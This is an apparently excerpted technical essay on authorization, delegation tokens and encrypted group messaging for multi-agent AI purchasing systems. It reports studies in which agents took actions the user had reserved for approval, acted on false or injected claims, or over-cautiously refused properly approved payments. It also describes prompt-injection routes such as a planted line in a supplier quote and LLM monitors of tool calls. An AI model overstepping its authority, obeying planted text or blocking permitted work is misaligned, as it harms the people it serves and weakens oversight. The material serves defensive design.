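Hardy gives the original example of this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, in a story he calls nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had no permission to change the billing file named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler used its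 own permission to overwrite the records.

The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, but it couldn't specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Checking file names didn't solve this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers had good reasons to write there. Tymshare then added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

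Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler.

B is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose S1 asks B to attach a file to its reply and gives the name of the file containing S2's quote. B has permission to open that file, so a check on B's rights succeeds. The request would fail if B's software opened files for S1 only through capabilities that S1 holds and never fell back on B's general permission when S1 lacked one. Hardy warns that some systems added capabilities to their older mechanisms and ended up with the drawbacks of both.

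### Exchanging one token for another

Sometimes B does want T to use part of B's authority. Suppose T needs to book a delivery on the buyer's account through a freight-booking service. If B lent T its token, T could book anything B can.

OAuth, the web's main standard for giving a program limited access to an account, instead lets B exchange its token at the buyer's authorization server for a new one that gives T fewer rights. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the buyer, and the booking service can't tell that T is calling. Under delegation, the token identifies the buyer as the party represented and T as the party acting. The buyer should choose delegation so that its logs record what T did.

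If T passes the job to a subcontractor, the new token can list the subcontractor as the current actor, with T and B as earlier ones. However, the standard forbids services from considering earlier actors when deciding access. If the buyer wants to refuse jobs that have passed through a certain firm, its authorization server must apply that rule before issuing the token.

A token that covers several rights and several services grants every combination of them. Suppose T needs to read the order system and write to the booking service. A single token for both would also let T write to the order system, so B should request two separate tokens. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if the buyer cancels B's token, T's may continue to work unless the developers have prevented this.

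Each handoff needs a reply from the authorization server. That is a small burden for six agents, but it grows if T's firm wants to divide the job among agents that the buyer's server has no record of. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore recommends token exchange for centrally managed systems and, for decentralized ones, tokens that holders can narrow without contacting the server.

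### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token of this type. The token uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with text to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code.

Let K be a secret key that only the booking service holds, and id a random label for the token. The service computes s₀ and gives B the label and s₀. B then adds two conditions, called caveats, for T:

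s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order = 118")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "price < 400")

B sends T the label, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When T makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the request meets every caveat.

T can't remove the price caveat, because that requires s₁, which T can't derive from s₂. T can add a caveat such as "price < 650", but the $400 limit still applies.

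A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party. For example, B could require the warehouse system to confirm that the goods for order 118 are packed.

Macaroons are bearer tokens, so anyone who copies T's macaroon from a log can use it within its limits unless a caveat ties it to T. Only a service that holds K can verify the chain, and any other party given K to do so could also create new tokens. Shared secrets of this kind caused the failure in the insurance test, where the hospital's agent raised its own limit.

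Later designs use public-key signatures, which anyone can verify without being able to forge them. Biscuit, a token format that extends macaroons this way, expresses its rules in a logic language, so the service needs a logic engine to check them. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes simpler limits on each argument of a tool call, such as an exact value, a list of permitted values or a numeric range. Each token also contains its holder's public key, and the holder must sign every request with the matching private key.

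Niyikiza's proposal is an internet draft that expires on 17 December unless someone renews it. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a competing draft from September, also limits delegation in scope, magnitude and time. *AGENTCAP* (2026), from November, adds rules about which types of agent may delegate to which, and checks at every link that nobody has revoked the token. These designs are similar, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing authority at each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

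### Booking one delivery below $400

Suppose the buyer's authorization server gives B a token to book deliveries for orders 118 and 119. Each may cost up to $2,000, the token expires at 6 p.m., and B may pass authority on once. B signs a narrower token for T. This token covers order 118 at a price below $400 and expires at 5 p.m.

T sends the booking service both tokens with its request. Under a simplified version of Niyikiza's rules, the service makes five checks:

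1. The authorization server signed B's token.
2. B signed T's token, using the key named in B's own token.
3. T's token is no wider than B's in its tools, orders, price, expiry time or number of handoffs.
4. The caller signed this request with the key named in T's token.
5. The request fits T's token.

If T asks for a $650 delivery, the first four checks pass and the fifth fails. T has other options, though:

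| What T tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask for a $650 delivery with its valid token | Check 5 fails because 650 is not below 400 |
| Change 400 to 700 in its token | Check 2 fails because B's signature no longer matches |
| Sign a new token for itself with a $700 limit | Check 3 fails because 700 is above T's limit, and B's token allows no second handoff |
| Use B's token directly | Check 4 fails because T doesn't have B's private key |
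| Book a $300 delivery, then another | All five checks pass both times |

The last row is a problem, because B meant to allow one delivery. Price and order limits apply to each request separately, regardless of how many came before it. The booking service has to make the booking and record that T has used its token in a single step. If it checks the record first and updates it afterwards, two requests that arrive together can both succeed.

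The same problem affects groups of agents. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that two agents with permission to make one purchase each will buy two items. A limit on the whole task needs a shared record in which each agent reserves its purchase before making it. They prove that such reservations keep a group within its budget if each one happens as a single indivisible step. They haven't measured their model in a working deployment.

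They also describe how a restriction can be lost between systems. A user's rule might be "send this summary to Alice", but the credential grants permission to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so neither enforces the user's rule. Similarly, a booking service would accept the $650 booking if it verified the signatures on T's token but never compared the price with the token's limit.

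### Restrictions lost in delegation

The booking service can enforce the $400 limit because the limit is in a token. Many agents instead pass restrictions to each other in ordinary prose, which the next agent may shorten or misread. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for the way restrictions lose their force as work proceeds. A restriction may still appear in the prompt or the final summary but no longer control the action it was meant to limit.

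In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep their instructions when nobody is attacking them. They wrote 600 office tasks, each including actions that the user had reserved for later approval. One task asks the agents to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but not to pay anything until the user approves. The agents have access to the payment tool throughout.

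The researchers ran the tasks with single agents, with networks of equal peers, and with hierarchies in which supervisors divide up the work. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. These are averages over the five models:

| Structure | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85% |
| Peer networks of two to eight agents | 0.7% | 86% |
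| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 94% |
| Two levels | 11.7% | 98% |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 99% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the supervisors' restatements of the task, which separate the user's restriction from the agents that hold the tools. The number of agents doesn't explain it, because the largest peer network had as many agents doing tasks as the deepest hierarchy. When a restriction was lost, it was lost at the first handoff more than 70% of the time.

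Their own figures suggest that lost wording is only part of the cause. With three levels of supervisors, Qwen3.7 Plus took unauthorized actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the researchers' language model judge found a lost or weakened restriction in only 1.3%. In most of the violations, then, the restriction had apparently reached the agent that broke it. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern, losing the restriction in 50.5% of tasks but acting against it in only 1%. (Every Sol rate is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that this model ran on about 200 tasks, although the paper gives 600 for all models.)

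Teams in which Sol led Nano workers took unauthorized actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for Sol alone and 9.4% for Nano alone. Sol dropped restrictions when it assigned the work, and Nano was less cautious about acting without them. Companies are likely to build such teams because cheap workers save money. If the buyer tests F's model alone, the buyer may learn little about how F will behave when another model supervises it.

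Xu and colleagues also tested two defenses. Both begin with a separate model that reads only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a policy stating whether the agents may use each tool now, after approval or never.

| Defense | How it works | Unauthorized actions | Required calls blocked | Effect on completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Compares every tool call with the original policy, which is stored outside the team of agents | Fewer in every model configuration | Up to 3.5% | Up to 4.5 points either way |
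| Chain | Passes the policy from agent to agent, and each may narrow it but not widen it | None | Up to 54.5% | A loss of up to 36.3 points |

The chain defense works on the same principle as narrowing tokens. It prevented every unauthorized action, but the agents often removed rights that the next agent needed because they couldn't predict what its work would involve. Ordinary software should therefore set T's limit instead of B's model, which would have to estimate how much authority T needs. The software can read the delivery budget from order 118 and write the limit into the token.

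The source defense required approval for some calls, but the main tests approved them all automatically and didn't count the results as violations, so the tests don't show whether a person would have caught a bad request. For the buyer, the source method suits payments well because the payment service can compare F's request with the original order, no matter how many agents have restated it.

### Who can deliver, authorize and execute

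Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, separate three powers that designers often treat as one. Suppose T tells B that the parts for order 118 have arrived and that the buyer should pay S2 $40,000. The framework describes the situation with three structures:

- The communication graph lists who can deliver messages to whom. T can deliver this claim to B.
- The authorization structure lists which sets of credential holders can approve each protected action. Any two of the buyer's three approvers can approve the payment, but T can't.
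- The execution graph lists who can ask a tool to perform an action, and whether the tool checks for approval first. F can ask the payment service to pay.

One party can hold several of these powers, but having one does not grant another. For example, an approver might have no access to the payment service, and F can request payments but cannot approve them.

The check takes place at the tool. Let π be the proof submitted with a request, S(π) the distinct principals whose signatures on it are valid, and 𝒬 the list of signer sets that may approve the action. The tool accepts the proof only if

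Bind(π) ∧ Fresh(π) ∧ there is a set Q in 𝒬 with Q ⊆ S(π)

Bind means the signatures cover this exact claim, action, object, version and scope, so approvals for $40,000 can't support a payment of $45,000. Fresh means the proof has not expired. The last condition requires enough of the right signers, and an approver who signs twice counts only once. The tool verifies the signatures itself and doesn't rely on a model's reading of them.

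### The authority cut

How many signers would an attacker have to compromise to get a false claim through this check? Zhu and colleagues call the smallest such number the authority cut:

κ = the minimum of |Q| over all sets Q in 𝒬

Let the buyer's approvers be P1, P2 and P3. If only P1 can approve payments, then 𝒬 = {{P1}} and κ = 1. Under the two-of-three rule,

𝒬 = {{P1, P2}, {P1, P3}, {P2, P3}}

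Every set has two members, so κ = 2. An attacker who controls P1 can't produce a valid proof, no matter how many agents repeat the claim.

Exceptions can lower the cut without anyone noticing. If the buyer also lets the finance director approve urgent payments alone, this adds a one-member set, and κ falls to 1 for every payment that anyone can label urgent.

The calculation assumes that the signers control their credentials independently and that honest signers don't approve false claims without evidence. If P1 and P2 keep their keys on the same server, one break-in can be enough. Signers who don't read what they sign violate the second assumption.

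### How models react to routes and identity cues

Zhu and colleagues tested how models behave on each side of these boundaries, using invented tasks such as deciding whether to reimburse an expense. In each task, the model could request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task had two versions, one where the claim was true and one where it was false. The visible text was identical in both, so the tests measured how readily the model acted on what it was told.

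The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick, though not all four qualified for every experiment. Changing only the route of a message made little difference. Over 120 tasks and 12,480 model calls, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect, defined as at least 10 points with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

Results varied more when the agents along the route could rewrite the message. In a 30-task test, actions based on false claims were executed less often with one route than with another. The difference was 33.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 (95% interval 16.7 to 50.0) and 16.7 points for Claude (3.3 to 30.0), with no clear difference for Llama or Nemotron. The wording changed along with the route, so the test can't separate their effects.

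Another experiment varied what the model was told about the sender. It used 60 tasks in both versions, five types of cue and three models, for 1,800 calls in total. The table shows how often each model chose the protected action when the claim was false:

| Cue attached to the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Words asserting authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
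| Verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Outdated or out-of-scope credentials | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Irrelevant metadata | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

A verified identity reduced how often Nemotron acted by 50 percentage points (95% interval 36.7 to 63.3). Its rate of acting on true claims also fell, from 56.7% to zero, so it had become less willing to act rather than better at judging claims. Irrelevant metadata instead raised how often it acted, to 83.3%. Llama acted on nearly everything unless the credentials were visibly outdated or out of scope.

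In a separate 24-task experiment with 1,008 calls, an authenticated sender with delegated authority made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 points more likely to act on false claims. The increase was similar for true claims. A "verified" label on B's messages could therefore make F more willing to pay, make it less willing or have no effect, depending on F's model. The label did not help the model distinguish true claims from false ones in any of these tests.

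Too much caution can also block valid requests. A further experiment used 7,440 calls to vary the signing rule. Under a two-of-three rule with two compromised signers, Claude chose the protected action in only 3.3% of cases where the claim was false. Under the same rule, it chose that action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true. An agent that refused nearly every properly approved payment would make the buyer's payment rule almost useless.

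### What the gate stopped

The clearest results come from requests with invalid proofs. Zhu and colleagues gave each model 240 such cases, drawn from 48 tasks, and placed the check described above in front of the tool:

| Model | Requested the protected action | 95% interval | Actions the tool carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0 to 2.1% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | No variation observed | 0 |
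| Nemotron | 52.1% | 39.2 to 64.6% | 0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 42.1 to 65.8% | 0 |

The gate refused all 257 requests. Zhu and colleagues stress that this follows from its design, because the gate rejects every invalid proof and the models had no way around it. If the buyer's payment service also had an older interface without the check, F could use it to pay without a valid proof.

After each refusal, the researchers showed the model an up-to-date official record, and all 257 responses chose a safe next step. This is encouraging, but the record gave the models information they lacked the first time.

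The models could detect some defects themselves. Of ten kinds of altered proof, only a reused, outdated one clearly lowered the request rate for at least three models. The drop was 73.3 points for GPT-5.4 but only 3.3 for Llama. A model can read a date in the text, but detecting a broken signature may require the tool.

Some designs use a second language model to check each tool call before it runs. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, tested five models that compared each call with the original task. They stopped 93.0% to 98.5% of malicious calls caused by prompt injection or poisoned documents. The best of the locally run models stopped about 98% but also blocked roughly 10% to 20% of harmless calls. If one call in a hundred were malicious, fewer than a quarter of the calls it blocked would be malicious. The attackers in these tests didn't adapt their wording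 to the model checking the calls.

A model judge can still help where nobody can write an exact rule, for example, to decide whether a web search fits the task. The payment rule is exact, so the buyer should enforce it with ordinary code.

### False claims with valid signatures

Suppose an attacker controls P1 and P2, and both sign a statement that the parts for order 118 have arrived when they are still at S2's warehouse. The signatures are valid, recent and for the right payment, so the gate accepts them and the buyer pays.

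Zhu and colleagues tested this with Llama, using 80 tasks and 960 calls. No false claim led to a completed action when fewer signers were compromised than the authority cut, but all of them did once the number reached the cut, under each of three signing rules. Llama was the only model to pass the experiment's preliminary checks, which included behavioral tests. It acted on 98.3% of unsigned false claims in the identity experiment, so the absence of completed actions below the cut isn't a sign that it is generally cautious.

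The gate can confirm who signed a claim, but it can't check the claim against what is in the warehouse. The freshness check doesn't solve this, because it measures only the age of the proof. If the approvers sign at 9 a.m. and the warehouse returns the parts as defective at 10, the proof may still be valid at 11.

The buyer could have the payment service check other records just before it pays. It could look for a warehouse receipt for order 118, compare the quantity with the order and confirm that nobody has already paid the invoice. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining authenticated sources, approval for specific actions and an independent check of the facts, but they haven't tested the combination. One way to build it would be to use a macaroon with a third-party caveat that requires fresh confirmation from the warehouse system.

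Such a check helps only if the approvers and the agents can't edit the record. If the warehouse system marks order 118 as received because T's agent reported the delivery, the payment service is reading T's claim a second time. A scan by warehouse staff would be better evidence, because an attacker who controlled two approvers would also have to falsify the scan or deceive the staff. But a scan can't establish whether the parts meet their specification, so somebody should inspect expensive orders before the buyer pays.

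## Encrypting group messages and controlling membership

Some work needs more than two agents in the same conversation. For example, B, F and L might compare the suppliers' bids in one channel, and the buyer doesn't want the broker that carries their messages to read the prices. Encryption can prevent that, but the members then need keys that nobody else knows, and they have to replace those keys whenever an agent joins or leaves.

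### Four ways to encrypt for a group

With pairwise encryption, the sender encrypts each message separately for every recipient. Removing a member takes no extra work, because the others just stop writing to it. However, pairwise encryption doesn't ensure that members agree on who belongs to the group. If F doesn't learn that an agent has left, F keeps sending that agent the prices.

With a single shared key, the sender only has to encrypt each message once. But anyone who steals the key can read everything the group has encrypted with it, and the group has to distribute a new key each time a member leaves.

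In a sender-key scheme, each member encrypts its messages with its own key and gives a copy of that key to every other member over pairwise channels. WhatsApp and Signal use this scheme, and *Analysis and Improvements of the Sender Keys Protocol for Group Messaging* (2023) describes it formally, based on Signal's source code and WhatsApp's security white paper. After each message, the sender can run its key through a one-way function to get the next key, so someone who steals the current key can't compute earlier ones. But as Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues point out in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, the thief can compute later keys and can often eavesdrop on that member indefinitely.

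RFC 9420 defines the fourth method, Messaging Layer Security (MLS). MLS arranges the members' keys in a tree, so one ciphertext (a piece of encrypted data) can carry a new secret to many members.

| | Pairwise | One shared key | Sender keys | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryptions per message, group of 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encryptions per message, group of 1,024 | 1,023 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encrypted keys needed to remove one of 8 | 0 | 6 | 42 | 4 |
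| Encrypted keys needed to remove one of 1,024 | 0 | 1,022 | 1,045,506 | 18 |

The sender-key numbers are high because the departing member has a copy of everyone's key, so in a group of eight, each of the seven remaining members must send a new key to the six others. The MLS numbers are for a tree in good condition and can be higher otherwise.

Pairwise encryption would be efficient enough for three agents, so the buyer's better reason to use MLS is that group members agree on who is in the group and can tell when anyone joins or leaves.

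### The two services behind an MLS group

MLS relies on an authentication service and a delivery service. According to *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* by Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, the authentication service issues credentials that tie an agent's name to its signing key, lets others verify a credential, and lets them check whether two credentials belong to the same agent. The buyer's certificate issuer could do this for B, F and L.

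The delivery service stores the keys that agents need to start a conversation, and it forwards messages. In the purchasing example, the broker would do both.

The members have to trust the authentication service. An attacker who controls it can obtain a credential in L's name and may be able to join the group as L. MLS also permits "basic" credentials, which only state a name, so the buyer should require certificates.

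MLS requires much less trust in the delivery service, which can't read messages, forge them or add itself to a group. The service can still delay or drop messages, and it can see the group's ID, how often the group sends messages and how long they are. If F answers only "yes" or "no" and doesn't pad its messages, their length could reveal the answer.

### From one epoch to the next

An epoch is a period in which a group's membership and keys stay fixed. Suppose B sets up a channel with F and L:

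1. F and L each upload a key package, a signed object that contains the agent's credential, the features it supports and a public key for encrypting to it.
2. B creates a group with itself as the only member, which is epoch 0. It downloads the two key packages and checks the credentials.
3. B sends a commit containing two proposals, one to add F and one to add L. A proposal describes a change, and a commit puts it into effect.
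4. Once the delivery service has accepted the commit, F and L each receive a welcome message with the secrets they need to join. B has encrypted these secrets with the keys from their packages.
5. The group enters epoch 1, in which all three agents know the same epoch secret.

A member can also propose a change and let another member commit it. An agent that wants to leave must do this because it can't commit its own removal. Members who have seen a valid proposal must send a commit before any more ordinary messages, so that they don't keep writing to an agent whose removal is pending.

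Two members may send commits at the same time, and the group can accept only one. The delivery service usually decides which came first, and the other member has to try again. In a very busy group, one agent might have to retry repeatedly.

Leaving out some optional inputs, each epoch secret comes from three values:

epoch secretₙ = KDF(init secretₙ₋₁, commit secretₙ, group contextₙ)

The init secret comes from the previous epoch, the commit secret is new, and the group context includes the group's ID, the epoch number and a hash of the tree. A newly removed agent has the init secret but not the commit secret, so it can't compute the new epoch's secret.

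Members use the epoch secret to derive a separate series of keys for each sender, and they delete each key after use. F can compute the keys for L's messages, since it needs them to decrypt the messages, but it can't write a message in L's name because every message also carries the sender's signature.

### Removing one member of eight

Let A to H be eight agents in a larger group. (In this example, B and F are not the buyer's purchasing and finance agents.) Each agent has a leaf at the bottom of the tree:

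```
              ABCDEFGH
            /          \
        ABCD            EFGH
       /    \          /    \
     AB      CD      EF      GH
    /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
   A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
```

Every point in the tree, or node, has a public key that all members know and a private key that only the agents below it know. For example, C and D both know the private key for CD, so anyone can reach the two of them with one ciphertext.

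Suppose A removes H. H knows the private keys for its own leaf, GH, EFGH and the top node, so the members blank all four, meaning that they delete the keys there. A then creates new secrets for the nodes above itself: AB, ABCD and the top. It derives each secret from the one below with a one-way function, so an agent that learns the secret for AB can compute the two above it, but nobody can work downwards. A sends the others four ciphertexts:

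| Key that A encrypts with | New secret inside | Agents that can open it |
|---|---|---|
| B | AB | B |
| CD | ABCD | C and D |
| EF | Top node | E and F |
| G | Top node | G |

All six can now compute the secret for the top node and derive the commit secret from it. H can't decrypt any of the four ciphertexts. If A had used the old key for EFGH, it could have reached E, F and G with one ciphertext instead of two, but H could have decrypted it too.

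The same count works for any full tree with 2ᵈ members when the removed member is in the other half. A needs d − 1 ciphertexts for its own half. In the other half, blanking the path above the removed member leaves d − 1 intact branches, and each needs one ciphertext. The total is

(d − 1) + (d − 1) = 2(d − 1)

With eight members, d is 3 and the total is 4. With 1,024 members, d is 10 and the total is 9 + 9 = 18. Removing a close neighbor takes fewer ciphertexts. If A removed B from the full tree of eight, it would need only two, one for CD and one for EFGH.

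### Why repeated removals can raise the cost

A's commit puts new keys only on A's own path, so GH and EFGH stay blank after H has gone. The next time A replaces its keys, it needs four ciphertexts instead of the three it would need in a full tree. EFGH gets a key again only when E, F or G sends a commit with new keys.

These gaps can accumulate. Suppose A belongs to a full group of 1,024. The 512 agents in the other half of the tree form 256 neighboring pairs. A removes one agent from each pair, and none of the survivors in that half sends a commit. Every node above the survivors in that half is then blank, so A has to encrypt to each of them individually. Its next commit needs 265 ciphertexts, 9 for its own half and 256 for the survivors in the other.

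New members also increase the number of ciphertexts a commit needs, because they don't yet have the private keys for all the nodes above them. In a group that one agent has just set up, most of the shared nodes are still blank, so the creator's next commit needs one ciphertext for every other member.

This could matter for a company that starts a fresh run of an agent for each job. MLS can treat each run as a separate member, which prevents a new run from reading messages sent before it joined. But hundreds of short runs a day would leave many blanks. The company can limit this effect by having its long-lived agents send commits regularly, which they should do anyway to protect their messages.

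### Forward secrecy and post-compromise security

Suppose an attacker copies L's keys on Tuesday. Forward secrecy keeps Monday's messages secret. Post-compromise security lets the group restore secrecy for Thursday's messages if L replaces its keys on Wednesday.

Forward secrecy depends on L deleting each message key after using it, along with outdated keys from the tree. Every other member must do the same, because they all derive the same keys. An agent that has been offline since Sunday may still hold the keys for Monday's messages, so an attacker who breaks into it could read them. Beurdouche and colleagues therefore advise evicting members that are idle for too long.

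Post-compromise security has more conditions:

- The other members have to process a commit with L's new keys. L can send that commit itself, but if it only proposes an update, nothing improves until another member commits it.
- The attacker must have stopped at copying keys. An attacker who still controls L's machine can send the update in L's place, and then the group has to remove L.
- If the attacker also copied L's signing key, L needs a new credential and somebody has to revoke the old one. Otherwise, the attacker can go on signing messages as L.
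- The delivery service has to pass on the commit. A dishonest one could work with the attacker and hold it back.
- L has to update each of its groups separately, because new keys in one group don't protect another.

How often should an agent update? Barnes and colleagues suggest intervals of hours or days, not milliseconds.

None of this helps against prompt injection. An agent that follows a planted instruction is still a valid member and has fresh keys after every update, so the group's only remedy is to remove it.

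### SLIM, a messaging protocol for agents

MLS doesn't specify how messages travel or how an agent finds a group. Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)*, propose a protocol that specifies both and can carry A2A and MCP traffic. Four Cisco engineers wrote the latest draft, dated 2 November, as part of the AGNTCY project. They submitted it as individuals, so it isn't an internet standard, and its intended status is only informational.

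SLIM routes messages by name. Names have four parts, organization/namespace/service/id, so the buyer's purchasing agent might be

buyer/procurement/purchasing/7f3a

A message addressed to the first three parts of the name can reach any running copy of the purchasing agent, and adding the fourth part selects one copy. Routing nodes forward messages without looking at their content, using a table of their connections and a table of who has subscribed to which names.

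Agents communicate in point-to-point or group sessions. A group session uses one channel for data and another for control messages, such as membership changes. One participant, the moderator, can invite and remove members. When the buyer's moderator removes an agent from an encrypted session, the session software sends the MLS messages that change the keys.

Participants send regular heartbeats, short messages that show they are still running. An agent can go offline and rejoin later without losing its membership. This is convenient but conflicts with the advice to evict idle members, so the buyer should set its own limit, such as removing an agent after a day without heartbeats.

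MLS encryption is optional, but without it the routing nodes can read everything, even if every connection uses TLS. Identity binding, the check that an agent's name matches its verified identity, is also optional. The last part of a name comes from the agent's authenticated identity, but Muscariello and colleagues state that the name by itself proves nothing. If the buyer leaves the check off, T could advertise a name that belongs to S2. The buyer should turn on both features and have its agents refuse any session that lacks them.

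SLIM lets an agent call several others at once by inviting them all into a group, and the agent gets back their replies labeled by sender. This would be a poor way for B to collect quotes from S1 and S2, because each supplier could learn that the other was bidding. The draft also doesn't say that members' replies stay hidden from each other, and every member of an MLS group has the keys to read them. B should open a separate session with each supplier.

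### Alternatives to SLIM

Many companies already run a message broker. In July, Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI*, compared SLIM with the main options. They favor their own protocol, but their descriptions of the others are useful:

| Protocol | Main strength for agents | Delivery | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
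| AMQP, used by RabbitMQ | Complex routing, and queues that survive restarts | At least once or exactly once | Not built in |
| MQTT | Very low overhead, for small devices | Three levels, from at most once to exactly once | Not built in |
| NATS | Lightweight, with several message patterns | At most once, or at least once with an add-on | Not built in |
| Kafka | High volume, and a history that agents can replay | At least once by default | Not built in |
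| SLIM | Group sessions and routing by name | Depends on the settings | Built in, but optional |

The gap in the last column is smaller than it looks, because MLS is designed to be embedded in other messaging protocols. The buyer could keep its existing broker and have the agents encrypt messages with MLS before sending them, but its developers would have to write the invitation and removal code that SLIM supplies. Kafka's replayable history would also be less useful, because agents that delete their keys can't decrypt old messages again.

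Some of the overview's claims for SLIM are too strong. It says that delivery is reliable and never loses critical messages, but in the November draft, acknowledgements and retries are configurable and don't apply to every session. It also says that SLIM's use of MLS protects against future quantum computers. That protection requires newer cipher suites, because the seven in RFC 9420 all use elliptic curves, which such a computer could break.

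Muscariello and colleagues also argue that an operator can eject a compromised agent at once by revoking its OAuth token, without changing the key tree. Revoking the token can cut off the agent's connection to SLIM, but the agent still has the keys for the current epoch. It can read any new messages it gets another way, such as through a dishonest routing node, so the group also needs to remove it through MLS.

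Neither document reports testing SLIM against attacks. For six agents, MLS over a broker that the buyer's engineers already understand would be a reasonable choice. SLIM becomes more attractive when agents at many companies often need to find each other and form groups.

### Who decides who may join

MLS checks that a new member's credential is valid, but not whether that agent should be in the group. By default, any member can add agents or remove other members. If B, F and L share an MLS channel and nobody has written further rules, L can add S1, and S1 will receive every price the others post from then on.

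The application has to supply the missing rule, which either the delivery service or the members can enforce. The delivery service can block unauthorized commits only if members send them unencrypted, which shows the broker who is in the group. If members encrypt their commits, each member has to apply the rule. This is more private, but they all need the same rule. If L accepts a new member and F rejects it, L and F end up with different keys and can no longer read each other's messages.

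MLS also lets newcomers add themselves. If a member publishes the group information needed to join, anyone who obtains it can join unless the application forbids it. A confidential channel should refuse such joins. The buyer can still get outside help with removals, because MLS lets a group list outside services that may propose changes. For example, the buyer's identity system could propose removing an agent whose certificate has expired, and a member would then commit the removal.

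### A dishonest moderator

SLIM's moderator limits the membership risk to one agent, but an attacker who controls that agent can admit anyone, so for membership it amounts to an authority cut of 1. If B is the moderator, a line planted in S1's quote could be enough to make B invite "an independent price analyst" to the channel. The moderator should therefore be an ordinary program that adds only agents from an approved list. SLIM permits this, since a separate channel manager can do the moderator's job.

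MLS makes an intruder visible because every member has the full list of members. People in a chat might notice a strange name, but an agent notices only if it is programmed to look. The software around each agent should therefore compare the member list with the approved list before sending anything. It should also count how many times each agent appears, because an intruder with help from a corrupt authentication service could join as a second copy of L, whose name is on the approved list.

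### Administrators that the protocol recognizes

Many messaging systems leave group administration to the application, so they offer no formal guarantees about membership. *Cryptographic Administration for Secure Group Messaging* (Balbás, Collins and Vaudenay, 2023) proposes moving this control into the cryptographic protocol. As an example of the danger, the paper cites "Burgle into the Group", an attack on WhatsApp groups that other researchers had reported. The attack exploits the server's position between the users when an administrator changes the membership.

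In their framework, some members are administrators, and the protocol enforces that role. If L weren't an administrator, the other members' software would reject its attempt to add S1, even if the broker forwarded it. Balbás and colleagues give two constructions with security proofs, and they built and measured an extension of MLS. They report little overhead compared with ordinary group key agreement.

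This approach would stop the broker, an outsider or an ordinary member from changing the group. It doesn't stop a dishonest administrator, who has the authority to add S1. To prevent this, the buyer would have to require a second approval, as it does for payments.

*Private Hierarchical Governance for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MlsGov, a prototype that could support such a rule. It adds roles, votes and programmable policies to MLS, and the members' own software enforces them. All members have to process the relevant messages in the same order. Otherwise, B might see "L is now an administrator" before L's invitation to a new supplier, while F sees the invitation first and rejects it. MlsGov therefore has the group agree on the order of its governance messages. It leaves ordinary messages out of this step to limit overhead.

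MlsGov also hides the moderators' identities from the platform, which Namavari and colleagues say the earlier design doesn't attempt. The buyer needs this less, but it could use the voting feature to require that two of its three approvers vote for each new member. The approvers should vote rather than B, F and L, since one planted instruction might fool all three models.

### What members can still do

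Every member of an encrypted group has the keys to read everything in it. *Bots can Snoop* (2024) treats this as a privacy risk of adding bots to group chats and bases its remedy on TreeKEM, the key tree design that MLS uses. In an ordinary MLS group, the buyer has to create a separate group for each set of permitted readers. MLS can branch a smaller group off a larger one, so B, F and L could keep the channel that includes T and discuss prices in a new one with its own keys. MLS leaves the application to control what each member may post or do inside a channel.

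A member can also replay another member's message within the same epoch. Suppose B, S1 and T share a channel, and B posts a signed order for 500 parts. The signature doesn't cover the counter that marks a message as new, so T could encrypt the same signed order again with the next counter value, and S1 might ship twice. Beurdouche and colleagues advise adding a unique identifier to the signed content. The sequence number in the buyer's signed envelope already serves as that identifier.

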